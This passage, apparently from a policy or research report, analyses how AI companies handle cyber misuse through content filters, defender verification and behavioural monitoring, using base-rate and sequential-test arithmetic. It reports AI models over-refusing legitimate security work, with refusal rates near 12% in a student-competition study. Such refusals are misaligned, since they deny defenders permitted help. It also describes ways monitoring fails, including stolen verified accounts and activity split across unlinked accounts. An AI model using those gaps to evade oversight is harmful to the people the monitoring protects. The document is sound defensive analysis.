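Approval covers independent bug hunting and work on an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Anthropic and OpenAI check users' identity much more thoroughly than their permission to test a particular system. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not ask to see signed permission before each session. OpenAI also makes authorisation a condition of use. A dishonest tester at an approved firm could therefore attack a system without its owner's consent and, at least at first, look like a colleague who has permission.

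### Verification in the reference traffic model

Suppose 60% of legitimate security sessions and 1% of malicious ones come from verified users, and the operator turns off the filter for those users. The filter still covers 39,960 legitimate security sessions and 99 malicious ones, as well as all the traffic unrelated to security.

| | Filter for everyone | Filter lifted for verified users |
|---|---|---|
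| False refusals in security work | 9,990 | 3,996 |
| False refusals elsewhere | 990 | 990 |
| All false refusals | 10,980 | 4,986 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 5 | About 6 |
| Precision | 0.86% | 1.9% |

Verification prevents more than half of the false refusals and lets through about one more attack, a much better tradeoff than any change of threshold offers. But it barely improves precision. Almost all unverified users are still legitimate, so about 98% of the remaining flags are wrong.

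Whether lifting the filter is worthwhile depends on the 1% figure. Lifting it avoids 5,994 false refusals no matter how many attackers get verified, but the number of missed attacks rises with the number of verified attackers.

| Share of malicious sessions from verified users | Extra attacks missed | False refusals avoided for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 6,300 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 1,260 |
| 20% | 19 | 315 |
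| 60% | 57 | 105 |

Lifting the filter is worthwhile if one miss does less harm than the number of false refusals in the last column. In the bottom row, attackers are as likely to be verified as defenders, so verification doesn't help tell them apart, and lifting the filter for verified users is no better than switching it off for a random 60% of security sessions. One attacker running 20 of the 100 malicious sessions from a single stolen account would be enough to produce the third row. All misses count equally in the table, but a verified attacker might do more damage because approval can include access to a stronger model.

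An operator can limit this risk by narrowing the filter for verified users instead of removing it. In the bell-curve model, a filter that refuses 1% of verified users' legitimate sessions would still catch 73% of their malicious ones, and would add about 600 false refusals. If only one malicious session comes from a verified user, the operator refuses about 820 legitimate sessions for each malicious session it stops. If 20 come from verified users, that number falls to 41. Both companies keep some safeguards on approved users, and OpenAI tells Daybreak members to expect some blocks.

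#### The effect on everyone else

Removing most defenders from the filtered group raises the base rate of misuse among the remaining, unverified security sessions from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 405. Before the change, blocking a session right at the filter's threshold was justified only if a miss was at least about 1,700 times as harmful as a false refusal. After it, the required ratio is about 690. An operator who thought the old threshold was right should therefore widen the filter until the harm ratio at the threshold is back to about 1,700, which would mean refusing about 17% of unverified defenders' sessions instead of 10%.

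Anthropic's policies may already reflect this logic. In its rules for Fable 5, it treated incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. Since October, it has listed incident response and malware analysis among the work Defense Access unlocks, and has told users of its general models that the safeguards may interrupt malware analysis. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to extend advanced defensive use through Daybreak Blue. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts assessed as higher risk.

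Neither example proves that verification made the default stricter, because the models had also become more capable of attacks. But once a company can tell refused users to apply for access, it has less reason to fix the general filter.

### Approval in the middle of an incident

If an organisation in Hugging Face's position applied for Defense Access when it discovered a break-in, it would wait two days even if Anthropic met its target. On an enterprise account, an administrator would then have to assign the access to the right staff. The published targets include no exception for emergencies.

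Supporters of verification can reply that security teams should apply before they need help. This is good advice for a company that has a security team. A small business without one may not have heard of the programme, but it would probably call in an incident response firm anyway, and that firm can get approval in advance. Under Anthropic's rules, approval takes about a week and covers the firm's service, so the firm does not have to apply again for each client.

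An operator could also match the speed of approval to the risk of the task. A log summary gives an intruder little, so a company could allow log summaries after a quick identity check and withhold exploit development until a full review. Anthropic does something similar by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest. This still leaves a two-day gap at the start, when responders may need help most.

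### Individuals, students and foreign defenders

Individuals can't apply for the offensive tiers at either company, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. A freelance penetration tester may not qualify, even if they do the same work as an employee of a testing firm. At OpenAI, the restriction matters more for newer models, because Daybreak Blue by itself doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. A freelancer who has passed every check open to individuals faces the same standard safeguards on that model as someone who has passed none.

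OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, many of whom could be learning security at school or in competitions. An adult student with a paid plan can apply to Anthropic but has to describe their security work, and a beginner may have none. A university can apply as an organisation, but this helps students only if the university gives them access.

Foreign defenders face further limits. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. In October Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel access, and whether the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign electricity company that wants its own team to test attacks on its grid may need to satisfy a government other than its own.

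These rules apply base rates to groups. If access in one country is more likely to reach a hostile intelligence service, the cost rule supports a stricter standard there, and honest analysts in that country face more refusals because of a risk they didn't create. They may also be best placed to protect local hospitals and utilities, so refusing them can leave those systems exposed.

The companies' main answer is to give excluded defenders the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, uses Mythos to scan an enterprise customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested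 fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. In October, Anthropic also launched free regular scans for open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has brought its models into the products of 16 security vendors and, according to its *Daybreak* page, offers $1 billion in subsidised access to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

A product with fixed outputs may work well for an open-source maintainer who needs to fix bugs, but not for an independent analyst studying an unfamiliar piece of malware, because the analyst's next question depends on what the last answer revealed and can't be planned for in advance. Subsidies make access affordable for people who qualify, but they do not by themselves help people the eligibility rules exclude.

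### Identity documents and stored conversations

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Some researchers use pseudonyms because they study criminals who might retaliate, so they have good reason not to link their legal names to a record of that work. Unlike independent researchers, staff at an organisation can avoid some of this exposure, because Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying, and an administrator adds the other users.

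Anthropic also requires most members to accept data retention so that it can monitor how they use the looser safeguards. Incident logs often contain working passwords and customers' personal data, which a defender may prefer to handle with a local model, as Hugging Face did. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can remain exempt in the programme, and Anthropic is preparing a service that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Individuals and small firms are less likely to get either arrangement.

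If the company stopped retaining data for everyone, the programme would be easier to join but also to abuse, because the company would have fewer records to show that an approved user was an attacker. Storing the data under the customer's control is a reasonable compromise if the company can still examine it when it suspects abuse.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

Thieves have more to gain from stealing a verified account than an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who, during several break-ins, stole AI companies' API keys, the passwords that let programs use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and anyone checking only the account's identity would have seen the legitimate owner. Anthropic does not say that the key came with looser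 safeguards, but the same theft would work against a verified account that relied on long-lived keys.

Both programmes try to make such thefts harder. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would work for a week at most unless the thief could also get its replacement. From 15 December 2026 this tier won't allow API keys, and members will need sign-in methods that resist phishing. OpenAI disables password sign-in for individual members and requires a security key that can't be copied. An intruder who controls a defender's unlocked laptop may still be able to use the account. Anthropic reduces this risk in its higher tiers by requiring company-controlled devices.

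Strong account security can also lock out defenders. According to OpenAI, a member who loses every sign-in method must wait 48 hours after entering a valid recovery key, and one who has also lost the recovery keys may never get the account back.

None of these controls stops a member who was dishonest from the start. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Bug bounties are rewards for reporting flaws, and an independent researcher might naturally use a record of earning them to show good standing. Anthropic tells applicants to make sure any bug bounty profiles they link to are public. If the attacker's claim was true, such a profile would have shown real skill while giving a misleading impression of their character. Operators therefore still need to monitor the people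 they approve.

### Companies as judges of who is a defender

Access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, and AI companies decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an early restricted model. Anthropic had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to the article. Axios also noted that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to release openly. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they may be deciding how well a competitor can serve its customers.

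Published criteria limit this power somewhat. Anthropic accepts credentials awarded by outside bodies, so it doesn't rely entirely on its own opinion of a testing firm, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI states that a purchase does not guarantee approval. Still, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

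Verification can go wrong even when nobody acts in bad faith. OpenAI found a technical error in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members, and invited them to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. A verification programme classifies people, so it has false positives and false negatives, as a filter does. A defender whom it wrongly rejects may lose more than one whose single request a filter refuses.

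An independent body could handle appeals, or accredit testers for several AI companies, so that one company's decision would matter less. Like the companies, it would have to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, and its certificate would not show that a system's owner had agreed to a particular test.

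## The view that misuse should be judged from behaviour over time

An identity check happens before the work begins, so it can't show what an approved user does afterwards. Supporters of behavioural monitoring would let more borderline requests through, keep a record of them, and act against an account when its activity as a whole points to an attack. They argue that a sequence of requests can provide the strong evidence that a single request usually can't.

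### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule extends to any number of independent observations. Each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio (LR):

odds after n observations = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

In the reference traffic model, one security session in 1,000 is malicious, so the odds start at 1:999. Suppose the user does something that an attacker is twice as likely to do as a defender. The probability of an attack rises only to 0.2%. Ten independent observations of the same strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

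1/999 × 1,024 ≈ 1.025

That is a probability of about 51%. Five such observations would give 3%, and fifteen would give 97%.

Ten observations that all point the same way are a favourable case, because real users also do things that make them look less suspicious. Suppose attackers take a certain kind of action in 60% of their steps and defenders in 30%. Each such action doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, and each step without it multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. These odds tend to rise for attackers and fall for defenders, with many reversals, and the operator has to decide when to stop watching.

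### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s. The operator first chooses α, the share of legitimate users it is willing to flag, and β, the share of attackers it is willing to miss. It then keeps multiplying likelihood ratios until the product crosses one of two thresholds:

- act if the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- clear the user if the product falls to β / (1 − α)

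With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the thresholds are 950 and 0.05. The upper threshold works because an attacker is at least 950 times as likely as a defender to produce any sequence that reaches it. If 95% of attackers reach it, at most 0.1% of defenders can.

In the example above, the test needs about 33 steps on average to decide about an attacker and about 16 to decide about a defender. A test with the same error rates but a fixed length would need about 55 steps for everyone. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about half the flags would be correct. A classifier that scored each session once would need a d′ of about 4.7 to do as well.

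Wald's thresholds control the error rates but not the precision. If only one session in 10,000 were malicious, a product of 950 would leave a 9% chance that the user was an attacker. The operator also can't clear an account permanently, because someone may steal it the next day. Each time the operator restarts the test, a legitimate user faces a new 0.1% risk of a false alarm, which adds up to about 10% over 100 independent tests.

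### Waiting before acting on an alarm

When attackers are rare, an operator who acts on every flag from an intrusion detector punishes many honest users, but ignoring the flags makes the detector useless. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed waiting for a calculated time after a signal before responding. They derived the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that works out each decision by taking later decisions into account. This policy was hard to apply, so they also derived a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common alternatives such as "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals.

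A myopic policy considers only the harm in the current period. In its simplest form, it uses the rule for blocking a session to decide whether to leave an account open for one more session. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker's next session would do 50 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. Suspending an account is then worthwhile if the probability that it belongs to an attacker is above about 2%. One flag from the reference filter, which has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, raises that probability to 0.9%, so the operator should wait. A second independent flag raises it to 8%, so the operator should suspend the account. If the next session would do 200 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the operator should suspend the account after the first flag.

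The best waiting time also depends on the detector's sensitivity, so *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) treats the detector's settings and the waiting time as a joint decision. For an AI company, this suggests that a filter used to start an investigation should have a different threshold from one that blocks requests on its own.

### When observations repeat each other

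All these calculations assume that the observations are independent among attackers and among defenders. They often aren't, as with the malware analyst whose similar code gets similar scores every day. If the last nine of ten observations add no information to the first, the probability after all ten is still 0.2%, not 51%.

The formula for combining two correlated classifiers extends to n sessions from the same user, where ρ is now the correlation between any two sessions within each group:

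combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table applies this to ten sessions that the reference filter has scored, with a d′ of 2.93 each.

| Correlation between sessions | Combined d′ | Legitimate accounts flagged if the operator catches 95% of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, watching an account forever would lower the last figure only from 1.1% to 0.6%. More of the same evidence adds little after the first few sessions, so the operator needs a different kind of evidence.

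Legitimate users who behave like attackers also limit how well behaviour can identify misuse. Suppose every attacker shows all ten signs on some list, but so do the 1% of legitimate users who test systems with permission. The complete list then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, however many signs it contains, and the probability of an attack can't exceed 9%. Behaviour has irreducible error for the same reason that content does. The benefit of judging behaviour over a day depends on whether fewer defenders look like attackers over that period than in a single exchange.

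### A responder's day and an intruder's day

An incident responder and an intruder might both have an AI agent run the same script to search a server for stored passwords and keys.

| | Incident responder | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the script | On a server that someone has already broken into | On a server the intruder has just entered |
| Question about a key it finds | Who owns this key, and has anyone misused it? | What does this key open? |
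| Next step | Cancel the key | Log in somewhere else with it |
| Next machines | Others at the same company with the same traces | Whatever the key gives access to |
| Result by evening | A list of exposed keys, a repaired server and a report | Copied data, and perhaps a second victim |

A defender and an attacker could make the same first request, but their actions differ once they use the result. The order of those actions helps distinguish the two, and an unordered list loses that information. Reading an attack log and then searching for keys suggests a clean-up, while searching for keys and then opening new connections suggests a break-in.

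A shift from finding a flaw to using it is similarly informative. A developer who finds a flaw in a program usually fixes it and tests the fix. Someone who finds the same flaw and then looks for other organisations that run the program is much less likely to be working on a fix. The number of targets matters less than who owns them, since an administrator may scan thousands of machines that all belong to one employer. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations in sectors from education to energy, as well as several governments. Few defenders would have permission to test systems with such varied owners, although a large security firm might.

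Penetration testers are the hard case for this view because they find flaws, exploit them and move from machine to machine, as intruders do. Testers usually work within one client's systems and finish with a report, but an intruder who attacks one company at a time can produce much the same record. Only the client's permission distinguishes the two, and a tester's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of that permission.

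Data on real attackers supports looking at what they do inside a network. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the accounts' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to another. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

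The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The median account used 16. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as a security firm, used 30 and got the maximum score, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in succession with little human direction.

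These results rank attackers against each other. The analysis includes no legitimate users, so it can't provide the likelihood ratios that an operator needs. Lateral movement may distinguish serious intruders from petty ones very well but still be a poor way to tell either from licensed testers. Anthropic could test this by scoring members of its verification programme in the same way.

### Links between accounts

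A company that hosts a model also has information from outside the conversations, such as how an account pays, when it was opened and which other accounts resemble it. The clearest published example is about copying models rather than hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. One set of accounts had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

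Such links can also mislead. Fifty testers at one security firm may share a payment card and an office network, work the same hours and ask similar questions. If the operator merges their accounts and adds up the flags, the firm's ordinary work may look like a campaign. A shared card shows that the accounts belong together, but it is little evidence of whether their owner is malicious.

### Enforcement against accounts at OpenAI

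For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI looked for suspicious users and moved them to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different approach for the next model, introduced in March. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. If these customers were outside its trusted access programme, classifiers blocked their high-risk messages individually. For everyone else, OpenAI monitored use and acted against malicious users afterwards. Without a record to examine, an operator has to decide on each message as it arrives, so customers who want more privacy may also get more false refusals.

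By September, OpenAI was scanning all conversations with GPT-6 Astra in real time as well as judging accounts. This fits the argument about waiting times, because Astra can do more harm in a single session than earlier models could.

OpenAI assesses the risk of cyber misuse across a whole operation, because a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful operation. When the company reviews a flagged account, repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can count as a pattern of escalation. It can respond by restricting or banning the account, monitoring it more closely, blocking more strictly, or inviting the user to apply for trusted access.

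Filters can make good use of sequential evidence by having a range of responses. Closer monitoring does little harm to an honest user, so it can start at a low probability of misuse, whereas a ban should require a high one. Stricter blocking needs more care because it can reinforce an early mistake. Astra can refuse most dual-use work from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and if those refusals counted as new evidence against the account, a wrongly flagged user could look more and more suspicious.

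Many people may also use a model through one business's account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. The company still describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool" and expects its automated systems to flag some valuable defensive work.

### Offline monitoring at Anthropic

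Offline monitoring examines stored conversations after the model has answered. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become apparent only when classifiers examine activity over a longer period.

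The real-time filter can therefore stop requests that would do serious harm immediately, such as a request for ransomware, while the offline monitor collects evidence about ambiguous ones. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to cover the techniques most typical of high-risk accounts. Anthropic is also developing signals for agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own.

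### How the companies found abusive accounts

The companies' threat reports describe what attackers did in much more detail than how they were detected. Anthropic identified the 832 banned accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team, but has not published a breakdown. After first detecting the GTG-1002 operation, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them.

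Where the reports do mention specific evidence, much of it comes from outside the AI company:

- OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with known Chinese-speaking threat groups. In at least one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register the account.
- In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), investigators connected accounts with criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups.
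- In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025), traces from the accounts matched a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions.
- Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

Evidence about an account, such as its registration address, is valuable because it is largely independent of what a classifier reads in the conversation. A defender and an attacker may send the same code, but few defenders register with an address that also sends phishing messages. However, this evidence is often available only after somebody has noticed an attack.

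The reports can't establish how well monitoring works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, including networks used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's count of 832 accounts gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed. Calculating precision would require knowing how many accounts the companies banned by mistake.

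### Harm done before the evidence is in

Critics of monitoring object that it lets an attack begin. In one break-in by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic found that only hours passed between first access and bulk data theft. In another, an intruder used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A hacktivist used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign and got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Banning an account afterwards can't take back stolen data or a working exploit.

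Supporters can reply that automated attacks also produce evidence quickly. Wald's test depends on the number of steps rather than the time they take, and an AI agent may take 33 steps within minutes. If software can pause the account as soon as the product crosses the threshold, the attacker may not get far. Pausing the account works for long intrusions in which most steps do little damage, but not when one answer does most of the harm, so an operator that relies on monitoring still needs to block the most dangerous requests immediately.

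### Activity spread over several accounts

An operator can combine evidence only if it knows that the evidence concerns the same person. Ten observations that each double the odds give a probability of 51% if they are all on one account. If they are split evenly across five accounts that the operator hasn't linked, the probability for each account is 0.4%. A banned user who opens a new account also starts with a clean record, unless the operator can connect it with the old one.

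Links through payment and timing restore some of the evidence, but one company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models at different stages. Anthropic and OpenAI share information with other companies for this reason. Sharing is most useful for firm identifiers, such as a server that attackers control. Sharing vague suspicions can do harm, because a defender whom one company wrongly suspects may then lose access at several.

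### Privacy and data retention

Monitoring over time requires someone to keep the data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that limit who can hold or read their information. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can examine material that automated systems flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

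On 1 September Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service that lets a customer keep its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review them. The company planned to make the service broadly available in the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready.

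The arrangement works particularly well against the theft of a customer's keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a stolen key produces requests that look ordinary one at a time. The customer is the victim, so it wants to stop the thief, and it can ask the key's owner whether they made the requests. A customer has less reason to act on a flag about its own misconduct. The arrangement relies on the assumption that large, established companies are less likely to engage in hacking than anonymous users, which is probably true.

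Customers also have to find people to review the flags. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, which determines how much evidence the system can add up, or explained why its general retention rule needs 30 days.

In August, OpenAI previewed its own solution, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the system searches for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the details and share them if it wants to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the claim about staff access because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

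This design protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. An intruder or a bank's own security team could trigger an alert labelled as severe cyber misuse, and OpenAI can't read the conversation to find out which it was. A customer that can't legally share its logs may have trouble proving that the alert was wrong.

### Human review and the base rate

People who review flagged accounts have the same base-rate problem as the software. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of real attackers and clears 90% of legitimate users. Among the sessions the reference filter flags, the reviewer would confirm about 86 of the 95 malicious ones, but also about 1,100 of the 10,980 legitimate ones. Only about 7% of the confirmed cases would be real attacks.

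Now suppose the same reviewer sees only security sessions that have crossed the upper threshold of the sequential test described above. About 95 are malicious and 100 are legitimate. The reviewer would confirm 86 of the malicious sessions and 10 of the legitimate ones as misuse, so about 90% of the confirmed cases would be real. At ten minutes per session, the review would take about 33 hours instead of 1,850. Human judgement is therefore most useful after the software has gathered several pieces of evidence.

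Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modelled this as two linked decisions: how to configure the detector, which affects the number of alarms, and whether to investigate an alarm or reject it outright. An operator that sets its threshold without considering how many reviewers it has may get more alarms than they can review. The calculation above also assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the software. A reviewer who reads only the text that triggered the flag may well misread it in the same way, while one who can telephone the customer can get new information.

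### Combining content, identity and behaviour

An operator doesn't have to choose one kind of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition:

log odds of an attack = log starting odds + log LR(content) + log LR(identity) + log LR(behaviour)

With base-2 logarithms, each point doubles the odds. Suppose the reference filter has flagged a session, and an attacker is 100 times as likely as a defender to produce its sequence of actions. Assume again that 60% of legitimate sessions and 1% of malicious ones come from verified users.

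| Evidence | Unverified user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1:999 | −9.96 | −9.96 |
| Flag from the content filter | +3.25 | +3.25 |
| Identity | +1.31 | −5.91 |
| Behaviour | +6.64 | +6.64 |
| Total | About +1.2 | About −6.0 |
| Probability of an attack | 70% | 1.6% |

The same conduct might justify suspending the unverified user but only monitoring the verified one. No single signal in the table would raise the unverified user's probability above 10%.

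The sum is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Suppose the behavioural score is high partly because the user asked for exploit code, and the content filter flagged the session for the same request. If the two signals together have a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 9.5 × 100, the unverified user's probability is 20% instead of 70%. To avoid counting the request twice, the operator should estimate how much the behavioural score adds once the flag is known.

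The points for a behaviour can also depend on whether the user is verified. Exploit development is suspicious from an unknown user but routine for a verified penetration tester, so it should add fewer points for the tester. An abrupt change in an account's working hours and targets should add more points if the account is verified, because it suggests that the account has been stolen. The −5.91 points describe verified users in general, so they don't apply to someone who has stolen a verified account.

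Companies can reduce the overlap by building safeguards separately. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. To account for the remaining overlap, an operator can fit one statistical model to all the signals together, but this requires many accounts that it knows to be malicious or legitimate. Existing classifiers and investigators caught most of the known attackers, so a model trained on them may give too much weight to the signals that exposed them and too little to signals that would reveal unnoticed attackers.

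## How often legitimate security work is refused

Identity checks and monitoring cost money and reduce privacy, and the case for them is much stronger if content filters refuse a large share of defenders' work. The worked examples assume that a filter refuses 10% of legitimate security sessions. No AI company has published the real figure for its filters. The available evidence comes from one academic study of older models, a few company statistics, some small tests and many complaints.

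### Prompts from a student competition

The most detailed study is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. It analysed 2,390 single-message exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of US students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission to do this work, so any refusal was a false refusal.

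The models refused 291 of 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. If each model had received all 2,390 requests, these rates would have produced nearly 870 refusals, so each probably received about 800.

The models most often refused requests for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis.

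Campbell and colleagues also compared prompts by wording, looking for eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for claims of authority, such as "authorized" or "blue team" (security jargon for defenders). The group sizes below are estimates calculated from the percentages, because the rates for each pair of groups, weighted by group size, must average to their combined rate.

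| Prompts | Refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a claim of authority | 21.8% | 130 |
| Without one | 11.6% | 2,260 |
| With an offensive term and a claim of authority | 50.0% | 10 |
| With an offensive term only | 28.7% | 110 |

The 50% in the table therefore represents about five refusals out of ten. The difference between prompts with and without offensive terms is much more reliable, but about 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none of the eleven offensive terms.

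Offensive terms and claims of authority do not explain most refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusals from those features alone, and it reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.572. A classifier that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, reached 0.827. They concluded that models refuse requests that resemble harmful content in meaning, whatever words the user chooses. The data contained no malicious requests, so the 0.827 measures how predictable the refusals were, not how well anyone could tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

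#### Claims of authority

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why requests with claims of authority are refused more often. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often make false claims. A third possibility is that students explained themselves mainly when they expected a refusal, in which case the riskier task caused both the claim and the refusal.

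To separate these explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts without the claims. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or by about ten refusals. This suggests that the claims caused some of the refusals, but the test lacks a control. The paper describes rewriting prompts that a model had refused, and because models' answers vary, some of those prompts would probably have succeeded unchanged on a second try. The rewrites also changed more than the claim. In the published example, a "competition try-out" became a "challenge", and a wish to train "our cyber athletes" became one to improve "our skills".

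#### How accurately the study counted refusals

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as "I can't help" and "potentially malicious". The first is a fairly reliable sign of a refusal, but the second could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. This method probably inflated the measured refusal rate for malware analysis in particular, and perhaps also the gap between prompts with and without offensive terms.

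Three of the researchers checked the phrase search by labelling 200 answers themselves. The search counted 50% of the answers as refusals, a majority of the three researchers counted 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. By these figures, the search wrongly counted 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 refusals. Campbell and colleagues concluded from this check that their published rates are upper bounds.

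The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The search found refusals in only 12.2% of the full data, so a sample in which it found 50% must have contained far more of them than usual. If half of the sample came from answers that matched a phrase and half from answers that didn't, 65% of the matches were real refusals, and so were 5% of the rest. For the full data, that gives

0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5% ≈ 12.3%

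The two kinds of error nearly cancel, but the estimate extrapolates from only five missed refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%. The rates for individual tasks are even less certain. The paper doesn't give the count behind the 43.8% for system hardening, which could be 70 refusals out of 160 or 7 out of 16.

#### What the study leaves open

All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations with different training. The study also tested only the models' own trained refusals, without the separate classifiers that companies now run alongside them. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra blocks a defender's request today.

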